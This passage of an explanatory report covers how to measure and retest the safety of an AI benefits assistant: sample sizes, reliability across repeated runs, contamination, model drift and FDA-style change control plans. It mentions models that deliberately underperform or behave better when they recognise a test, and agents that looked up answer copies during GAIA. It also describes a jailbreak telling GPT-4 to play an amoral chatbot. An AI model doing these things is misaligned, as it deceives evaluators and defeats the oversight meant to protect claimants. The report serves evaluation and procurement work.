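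Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones can be an alternative to a larger test. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 example. These success rates are hypothetical, and a tester would have to establish them for a real attack. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems cannot help distinguish them, however high its success rate.

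### What the calculation assumes

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Many benchmarks violate both assumptions.

Repeated runs are the most common problem. The agency's 10,000 trials were 2,000 items run five times each. If all 20 failures came from four items that failed every time, the agency effectively has four failures in 2,000 trials. The observed rate is still 0.2%, but the upper bound rises from 0.29% to 0.46%, or about 230 unauthorised changes a year. At the extreme, a vendor could reach 300 trials by running ten items 30 times each. If the assistant always gives the same reply to the same item, those 300 trials count as only ten, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Twenty rewordings of one question about appeals cause the same problem, but less severely.

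Trials can also affect each other through the test software. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested business agents and reset the database before every attempt, because a change left over from one attempt could spoil the next.

Making the test items representative is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what claimants will ask. Suppose 5% of requests to change a record come from people whose authority has lapsed, and the assistant's only mistake is to accept one in five of these. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but if the test contains no lapsed authorities, it will pass all the trials, whether there are 300 or 30,000. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

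Testers may have good reason to use an unrepresentative mix of requests, for example one with far more requests from impostors than the agency gets in actual use. The agency then has to weight the results by how common each kind of request is in actual use, as with the refusal rates above.

### Two bidders, two points apart

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between products. Suppose vendor A's assistant handles 92% of 500 items correctly, and vendor B's handles 90% of a different 500. The 95% margin on the difference is:

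1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 3.5 percentage points

A's assistant could therefore be anywhere from 5.5 points better than B's to 1.5 points worse, so the test does not show which is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points, the agency would need about 3,200 items for each vendor. The gap that chance alone produces between the best and worst scores grows with the number of bidders. If ten vendors offered equally good assistants, each correct 90% of the time, and the agency tested each on a separate set of 500 items, the best and worst scores would typically be about four points apart.

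The agency can get more out of 500 items by giving both assistants the same ones. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for such pairs, looks only at the items on which the results differ. Here are two ways in which A could get 460 items right and B 450:

| | The assistants mostly fail the same items | The assistants mostly fail different items |
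|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 445 | 420 |
| Only A correct | 15 | 40 |
| Only B correct | 5 | 30 |
| Neither correct | 35 | 10 |
| A's lead | 2 points, ±1.7 | 2 points, ±3.3 |

A is probably better in the middle column, but the agency still cannot tell which product is better in the right-hand column. Pairing helps most when the same items are difficult for both products, which is likely if both vendors build on similar models. If the agency runs each item several times, it can compare the number of successes per item, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with a related test.

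To use pairing, the agency has to require every vendor to take the same test and keep each vendor's result for every item. Two published percentages are not enough, even from the same benchmark.

### The test items and the wider class

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those. The agency wants to know how the system would do beyond its 500 items, so it needs generalized accuracy. This is less certain, because another 500 items might have been easier or harder.

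Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that shows where the extra uncertainty comes from. With M items and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

(D + R/N) / M

D is the variation in success rates between items, and R is the average variation between runs of the same item. Adding more runs per item reduces only the R term, while adding more items reduces both terms. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the D term drops out because the items are fixed.

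Suppose the assistant always succeeds on 80% of items and succeeds half the time on the other 20%, for an average of 90%. Then D is 0.04 and R is 0.05, which gives these 95% margins:

| Test | Margin for the items in the test | Margin for all similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one run each | ±2.0 points | ±2.6 points |
| 500 items, five runs each | ±0.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| 500 items, unlimited runs | None | ±1.8 points |
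| 2,500 items, one run each | ±0.9 points | ±1.2 points |

The second and fourth rows both need 2,500 runs. If the agency wants to know the average success rate, it should spend its budget on new items. It also needs some repeated runs to find out whether the assistant behaves the same way each time.

Keller and colleagues applied their methods to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, says that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If two vendors' systems differed in this way, the agency could truthfully say that one did better on the test, but it would have no good evidence that claimants would notice a difference.

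The researchers recommend generalized linear mixed models, which use all the results together to estimate how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. This method often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions. It can also expose odd features of a test, such as GPQA-Diamond, where the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. Officials who sort their test items into "easy" and "hard" by intuition may be just as wrong about what is difficult for an assistant.

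Generalized accuracy is still not enough for the agency, because it covers only questions similar to those in the test. If every test item involves a polite claimant with complete documents, it does not cover claimants who are rude or have documents missing. The study also used tests of knowledge and reasoning, where errors are far more common than one in 10,000, so it does not show how well the method would estimate very rare failures.

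### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average can hide how failures are spread across tasks and people, which matters especially for agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains that if runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs therefore has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row.

Suppose 125,000 claimants each contact the benefits assistant eight times a year, and it handles 90% of the conversations correctly. If its failures are random, about 71,000 people will experience at least one that year. If it always fails the same 10% of claimants, perhaps because of how their files are organised, it will fail only 12,500 people, but it will fail them every time. The success rate is 90% in both cases. The agency could find the cause of the second pattern and send those claimants to a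 clerk. It would be much harder to protect people from random failures.

Real agents fail partly at random and partly on particular tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 tasks that involve completing financial audit spreadsheets, with eight runs per task. The best model passed 69% of runs and succeeded in all eight on 44% of tasks. With the same 69% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight on only about 5% of them, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that failed at random would need to pass about 90% of runs to match the model's 44%.

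Li and colleagues ran 507 tasks 20 times each, in areas such as retail, hotel booking and car insurance. A simulated customer talked to the agent, and a program then checked the dummy records for missing, wrong or unrequested changes.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

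The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is nine points in the middle column and 30 in the last. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows that the order can even change. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on slightly more runs than GPT-6 Astra (26.6% against 23.4%), but GPT-6 Astra did so in all five runs on more tasks (15 against nine). A programmer can try several times and keep the best result, but that option doesn't help a claimant whose payment has already gone to the wrong account.

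Agents with similar success rates may also fail in different ways. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in about two thirds of runs, and the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers assigned each failed run to one main type. In the type closest to an unauthorised change, the agent altered a record but left it in the wrong state. This type made up 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's, or roughly 0.7% and 2.9% of each agent's total runs. For a benefits agency, this fourfold difference would matter more than the overall scores.

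#### Has reliability improved?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve metrics in four groups to measure how dependable agents are. It tests them on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. It leaves out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

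| Group | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, caused tool errors and changed data formats | Most agents coped with errors and new formats, but rewording still caused trouble for many |
| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was in its result | Newer models judged their average success better, but often could not tell which tasks they had failed |
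| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The preprint covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The final version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

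This finding gives buyers a reason not to assume that a newer, more accurate model is more dependable. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because reliability is an average of several scores. Most agents already score close to the maximum for handling tool errors and new formats, so those scores have little room to rise. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that fails all five runs gets the same perfect score as one that succeeds in all five, so buyers have to read the score alongside accuracy. The researchers also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and another might give different results.

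Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. They also argue that agents need to be more reliable when nobody checks their work. If a clerk approves every change to a record, an assistant that is right 90% of the time may be useful. Without the clerk, nobody would catch the roughly 5,000 mistakes it would make in 50,000 requests.

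In their comment, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement for testing. NIST's draft guidance had presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### Items the model has seen before

A model that passes a test may still fail in service if the test items or their solutions were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it happened with the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The model can then repeat the expected response without being able to handle a new case.

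An assistant can fail much less often in a safety test than in use if it has already learned the right responses to the test items. Suppose it makes unauthorised changes in 2% of new cases but has learned the right response to 90% of the test items. Its failure rate in the test will be 0.2%. An agency with 50,000 new cases a year will then expect 100 unauthorised changes and get 1,000. A longer test will not help if the extra items come from the same published collection.

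An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during a test. When the Princeton researchers audited the software they had used for GAIA, they found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The agents could also access a file that contained the correct answer. The researchers blocked known copies and removed the answers from the file. They had already published results before making these repairs, which shows how easily experienced testers can overlook such a leak.

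Held-back test items are the usual protection, but they may not stay secret for long. If the vendor hosts the assistant, every test message passes through the vendor's computers, where it may be logged and later used for training. The agency could forbid this in the contract, but a breach would be hard to detect.

It could also write new versions of old items, with different names, dates and relationships, and test the assistant on both. If the assistant succeeds on 98% of the old items but only 90% of the new ones, and the new ones are no harder, it has probably learned the old test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate such variations automatically.

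### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The Princeton audit found an obvious clue in some file paths, which contained the benchmark's name. The researchers removed it, but did not report whether any agent had acted on it. Kaur cites earlier research in which models deliberately did worse on tests they had detected. A buyer has more reason to fear the opposite, an assistant that follows the rules more carefully during the test than afterwards.

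Running more trials does not help if the assistant behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because the same bias affects every trial. Even 30,000 clean trials would show only how it behaves under test. The formula would still give an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate, but that bound would not apply to real claimants' cases.

The agency can remove the obvious signs of a test by giving its dummy claimants ordinary names and histories, using the same instructions and tools as in service, and mixing test messages with normal traffic. A model may still detect subtler differences.

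The agency can also check the test result against real conversations. Suppose the assistant made unauthorised changes in 0.2% of test trials, and clerks then review a random sample of 2,000 real requests and find 12 unauthorised changes, or 0.6%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The agency would know that the test result had not carried over to service, but it would still need to find out whether the assistant had recognised the test, had learned the test items in training, or was receiving requests that the test had left out.

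## Why does a test result expire when the system changes?

The benefits agency's test result applies only to the exact configuration that was tested. If the vendor replaces the model, or the agency connects the assistant to tax records, the old failure rate is for a system no longer in use. The new system may be safer or more dangerous, but the agency can't tell which from the old result.

### Who knows about a change

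The four sources of change in an adaptive system differ in who finds out and in what the agency can detect from outside.

| Source of change | What alters | Who knows | What the agency can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | The model itself, often in small steps | The vendor | Large effects, if it repeats its tests. Single steps are usually too small |
| Vendor updates | The model, its instructions, its filters or the computers that run it | The company that made the change, and sometimes nobody | That something changed, often cheaply. The effect on safety only through new tests |
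| Stored memory | What the assistant reads before it answers a particular claimant | Often nobody | Little, unless it can read the stored notes or test with long histories |
| New data or tools | What the assistant can find out or do | The agency | Everything, if its own departments tell each other |

Even careful customers can miss a vendor's update. A customer's software sends its requests to an endpoint, a fixed web address for a particular model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for managing updates, points out that providers can change the model, its safety policies or its hosting while the address stays the same, whereas users of an ordinary software library choose when to install a new version. Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that its system has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025,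 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

Stored memory is harder to test because the assistant starts with no notes on the agency's dummy claimants, so the test shows only how it treats a new claimant. A year later, the assistant may hold notes from eight conversations with the same woman, including a note that her brother may act for her. Testers can imitate this by giving some dummy claimants long histories and outdated notes.

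Sometimes the assistant stays the same while its users or circumstances change. If a recession doubles requests to change a record, from 50,000 to 100,000 a year, a failure rate of 0.2% means 200 unauthorised changes instead of 100. If the new requests resemble the old ones, the agency only has to redo this calculation with a new use profile. If parliament shortens an appeal deadline, the agency has to correct its answer key and rerun the affected test items. If fraudsters invent a new approach, it needs new items. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing health-care AI, notes that 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers monitoring for a similar problem, data drift, which is a change in the data a system receives in use.

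### Measured changes in hosted models

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These models are long out of date, but it is still instructive that they got better at some tasks and worse at others.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
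|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered sensitive questions directly (lower is safer) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered the same questions under a jailbreak attack | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Identified prime and composite numbers correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Wrote code that passed once the extra text was gone | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

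The jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, told the model to play a chatbot with no morals. GPT-4 became safer both with the jailbreak and without it. When asked plainly, GPT-3.5 went from answering two of the sensitive questions to answering eight, but with only 100 questions, that rise could be due to chance.

An update can improve a model and still break a customer's system. In the code tests, GPT-4's June version wrote correct code more often, but it put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. The benefits assistant could fail in the same way if its records software expected only a date and an updated model added a friendly sentence.

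The choice of test items can also hide a regression. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it would have scored near 100% on a test with only composite numbers and near zero on a test with only primes. Averages can hide changes too. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

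Chen and colleagues could make these comparisons because OpenAI kept both dated versions available. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT over several months, had to infer updates from sudden changes in its results. On one reading test, ChatGPT's score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and the researchers suggested a new version was the cause.

#### Undisclosed changes since 2025

Recent methods can detect a change much more cheaply than a benchmark can. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months by sending each one the single letter "x" every hour. Each request asked for one token of output (a word or part of a word) and the log probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each possible token. Because these numbers fluctuate slightly from request to request, the study compared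 averages over successive groups of 24 requests and flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal range.

Researchers tracking AI model endpoints found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, including one at xAI and none on OpenAI's 19. They tracked the OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so finding no changes is still compatible with each one changing every two or three years. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A host may run its own copy of such a model, and customers may wrongly assume that the published name guarantees a fixed product.

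When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the researchers could not tell whether a provider had replaced the model or only the hardware it ran on.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues avoided the need for them by searching for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two words. Even with randomness at its lowest setting, repeated requests produce both words. A tiny change to the model tends to make one word more likely, so the other stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an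 earlier selection for 23 days, and eight of these showed a lasting change. In one case, the host's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

These studies show buyers that a model can change under a stable name, but not how often an update makes a model less safe. The rates may also differ under a government contract, because the second study mostly concerned cheap public endpoints. Other evidence suggests that changes can damage safety. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. They also cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, whose title states that further training can compromise safety "even when users do not intend to". This is a particular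 concern if the vendor retrains the benefits assistant on clerks' corrections.

### How many trials it takes to notice

Suppose the assistant gives seriously wrong advice in 1% of conversations, and an update raises this to 2%. Over a year, that would mean 10,000 more people with wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency needs this many independent trials for each version:

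n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Rarer failures take far more trials, even if the rate still doubles:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

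If the vendor updates the assistant monthly and the agency keeps its old results, the agency needs about 27,600 new trials a year to look for a rise in seriously wrong advice from 1% to 2%. If clerks read the replies at two minutes each, reading them takes 920 hours, roughly half a year for one full-time employee. Unless the agency tests before release, claimants use the new version while testing is under way. If the rate has risen to 2%, a two-week delay would mean about 385 extra cases of seriously wrong advice.

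Pairing the results item by item, as in the comparison of bidders, can reduce the number of items needed. If the update adds new failures but fixes none of the old ones, about 800 items are enough.

Monthly testing can also raise false alarms and miss slow declines. Even if no update has any effect, twelve comparisons a year carry roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one result that wrongly suggests the assistant has become worse, so the agency should rerun a suspicious test before it blocks an update. If each update adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, the rate rises from 1% to 2.2% in a year, but detecting a single step would take about 163,000 trials per version. The agency should therefore compare every update with the version it originally accepted as well as with the previous one. With 2,300 trials per version, the comparison with the original would have about a 90% chance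 of detecting the full rise by the end of the year.

### Freeze, retest or monitor?

The agency can freeze the assistant, retest it after every change, retest in proportion to the change, or monitor it continuously.

| Approach | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Running an old version for one customer, for as long as the vendor agrees | Security fixes, and harm from new memories, data or users |
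| Retest after every change | About 2,300 trials per update in the example, and slower updates | Changes that nobody reports |
| Retest by size of change | Fewer trials, but someone has to classify each change | Small changes with large effects |
| Monitor continuously | Very little for automatic probes, much more for human review | Rare failures, until claimants have already suffered them |

Freezing a system keeps its old test result relevant for longer, but it also keeps the system's weaknesses. An agency that froze GPT-4 in March 2023 would have kept a model that answered 78 of 100 sensitive questions under the jailbreak, while the June version answered 31. But the agency would have avoided a regression in formatting. The March version gave answers in exactly the requested format 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, largely because the June version kept using a capital letter.

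A frozen assistant therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. If someone publishes a trick that makes the assistant accept lapsed authorities, the agency could switch off the assistant's ability to change records, install the fix, run the relevant tests and switch that ability back on. Claimants would wait longer for a change of address, but nobody could use the trick to divert their payments.

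A promise to freeze also needs checking, because providers often offer endpoints with a fixed version but customers ordinarily cannot verify that the version stays fixed. Hourly log-probability checks would cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, excluding staff and software. However, a provider could recognise the checks and answer them from the old model. The checks could also miss changes that might not affect the first word of a reply, such as a setting that shortens long replies.

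Retesting after every change gives the strongest evidence, if the agency hears about every change and can delay it. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic "compatibility gates", which block an update that fails the buyer's safety or performance standards until someone has reviewed it. A gate only works if the old version keeps running in the meantime. If the vendor has already withdrawn it, the agency must either accept the new version or suspend the service.

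Matching the amount of retesting to the size of a change saves work, but the vendor's description is a poor guide to that size. For example, the extra marks around GPT-4's code were a trivial edit with a large effect. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, provides a better measure by calculating the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions. An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. If the assistant handled 2,000 test requests and 30 outcomes changed, the agency would inspect those 30 before deciding whether to run the full test.

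This measure doesn't show whether a changed outcome is an improvement, and it can miss new errors. If both versions answer a question about appeals but the new one gives the wrong deadline, it records no change. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately. It also recommends two sets of test items for each update, a permanent one for comparison and a fresh one that reflects changes in real requests.

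Continuous monitoring is the only one of the four that covers real claimants, but it is slow. If clerks review 100 conversations a week, they need 23 weeks to review 2,300. With monthly updates, the system would go through about five versions in that time, too fast for the clerks to tell which one had caused a problem. Cost has also stopped some automatic programmes. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A benefits agency could easily afford that.

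A combination seems best for a system that can change records. The agency could freeze the version by default, probe it every hour, review a sample of real conversations and retest when something on a fixed list happens. Any timetable is provisional, but a list of retest triggers for the assistant might look like this:

| Trigger | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new tool that can change records | Runs the whole test before release |
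| New instructions, filters or hosting | Runs the permanent test items, then the whole test if any serious outcome changes |
| A new data source | Runs items that use the source, and items on disclosure |
| A probe detects a change that nobody reported | Stops changes to records and runs the permanent items the same day |
| A new benefit rule or a new type of fraud | Corrects or adds items and runs them |
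| Six months without any other trigger | Runs the whole test, with long histories for some dummy claimants |

### The predetermined change control plan

American regulators can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer must submit a new application to sell a device if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For AI products that improve frequently, this could mean a new application for every significant update. Since 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to make planned changes without a new application if FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan and the changes follow it.

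FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for AI products. FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release each change. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.
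- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA's guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must still get authorisation. The guidance covers both updates that people install and continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. FDA advises manufacturers to keep test data separate from the data used to build the model, and generally to collect the two at different sites. Otherwise, the model could do well in the test by relying on peculiarities of one hospital that are absent at others where the product is installed.

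A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission if the plan doesn't cover it, and so does a major change in intended use. Smaller changes need only internal records or, for some high-risk products, a periodic report. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling and a duty to notify if the changed device does not work as intended.

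Many new devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law allows comparison only with the version that FDA originally authorised, so a series of small losses cannot gradually lower the standard for later products.

#### How manufacturers have used it

A minority of manufacturers have adopted these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 AI devices from 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the plans were for radiology devices, which often have one narrow task. The count does not show how many updates manufacturers made under the plans or whether patients benefited.

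Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the updated product had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient could appear in both the training data and the final test. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one for particular groups of patients.

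FDA does not allow plans to cover every change. Its separate draft guidance for all devices recommended including only a limited number of changes and ruled out an example involving heart-rhythm alarms in hospitals. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* objected that the example did not seem likely to introduce a new risk. If specialists disagree about a single alarm, an agency and a software vendor will probably also disagree about which changes to an assistant are predictable enough for a plan.

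#### Would it work for a general-purpose model?

Such a plan could work well for the parts of the benefits assistant that its vendor controls. The vendor could declare that it will add new benefit rules every month, adjust the instructions and retrain a filter on clerks' corrections. For each change, it could commit to at most 0.1% unauthorised changes to records and to results no worse than the originally accepted version's. A tool that can stop payments would fall outside the plan. The EU AI Act's exception for planned changes to learning systems is based on the same idea.

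A plan for replacing the underlying model is much harder to write. A radiology company can declare that it will retrain its software on images from another scanner and then measure how often the software finds a known disease. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know which abilities the next version will gain or lose, and cannot list what customers will do with them. "Improves reasoning" is too vague for a plan. The developer could still accept fixed limits on known failures, but those limits would not cover unforeseen failures.

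Comparisons between groups of users also require many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in each of the ten languages its claimants use, the agency needs 23,000 trials per version instead of 2,300. It might run all of them only for new models and test just the most common languages after smaller updates.

When many agencies use the same system, they can share most of the retesting, but they might disagree about whether to accept an update. If 100 agencies each ran 2,300 trials after every update, they would run 230,000 in total. If a central body ran the 2,300 common trials once and each agency added 300 for its own files and tools, the total would fall to 32,300. But suppose an update fixes a security hole for all of them and doubles the rate of wrong benefits advice. Ninety-nine agencies may want it immediately, while the benefits agency wants to keep the old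 version. The vendor then has to maintain and secure two versions, and a third if another agency rejects the next update. The FDA avoids much of this problem because it makes one decision per device for the whole US market. General-purpose AI has no equivalent authority, so a vendor is likely to agree to a plan only if it can offer the same one to many buyers.

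## What would a standard have to specify?

A vendor can offer many agencies the same safety test only if a standard describes the test precisely enough for different testers to get comparable results. Two documents from 2026 come closest to such a standard. They explain how to run a test but do not define what counts as passing it.

### The nearest existing texts

NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The guidance is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also invited comments from procurement specialists. There was no sign of a final version by late November, when the agency released a draft on a different kind of test (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven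 Uplift*, 2026). Uplift is the extra help an AI system gives a person with a task, and SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI.

The first part of AI 800-2 covers objectives. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then document whether each benchmark measures their target directly or only something related. The benefits agency might write that it wants to know how often the assistant changes a record without valid authority, so that it can decide whether a clerk has to approve each change. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, evaluators may choose to measure worst-case instead of typical behaviour when the stakes are high.

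The second part covers the protocol. Evaluators should aim for comparable results, realistic conditions and reasonable cost, and decide how far to adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens so that one product can't outscore another just by using more computing power. Evaluators should also decide explicitly what internet access to allow.

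The third part covers reporting. Evaluators should state the uncertainty of each result, consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and claim no more than the test can support.

Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks that stay stable over time and have verifiable results, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. An automated benchmark would therefore suit the benefits assistant's changes to records, but not its reply to a newly bereaved man.

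The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide for outside testers when its members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on NIST's draft, with more practical detail but a narrower scope.

| Decision | NIST's draft | The network's guide |
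|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The evaluator decides and documents it | The same |
| Which test items to use | The evaluator selects benchmarks | The evaluator selects existing benchmarks. Writing new ones is out of scope |
| How many runs per item | The evaluator weighs cost against uncertainty | Several, within the evaluator's budget |
| How to test agents | Included | Out of scope, though many of the practices also apply to agents |
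| How to test resistance to attackers | Not its main subject | Out of scope |
| What result is good enough | The evaluator decides | The evaluator decides. Interpreting results is out of scope |

The benefits agency needs much of what the guide leaves out. Its assistant is an agent, impostors will try to deceive it, and no existing benchmark covers the agency's own rules.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, applied NIST's draft guidance to language models that recommend houses to buyers, and concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it and 17 other organisations asked for compulsory discrimination tests, stricter requirements in fields such as housing and healthcare, and advice on what to do when a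 test reveals harm. These groups campaign on discrimination, so their priority is unsurprising. Their general point about choosing what to measure still holds, because an evaluator could follow every practice in the draft and test only for something trivial, such as spelling mistakes. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to cover evaluations for certification, which would bring the guidance closer to what buyers need.

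### Uses, harms and the product

A standard should start with the use profile, in which the agency gives the yearly number of each kind of request, says who sends it, and names the source of each estimate. Where an estimate is little more than a guess, the agency should give a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 attempts a year to obtain a claimant's address. Without a use profile, each vendor can choose its own mix of test requests, and a vendor with a weak product could fill its test with easy questions about payment dates.

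The standard would next have to specify the harms and a severity scale. The illustrative scale below is based on what happens to the person and whether anyone can put it right.

| Severity level | Effect on the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial | Has to ask again | A muddled reply or needless refusal |
| 2. Recoverable | Loses time or money that the agency can fully make good | A wrong answer about a rule |
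| 3. Serious | Goes without money or a right for a time, even if the agency later restores it | An unauthorised change to bank details |
| 4. Irreversible | Suffers harm that nobody can undo | An address disclosed to a violent former partner |

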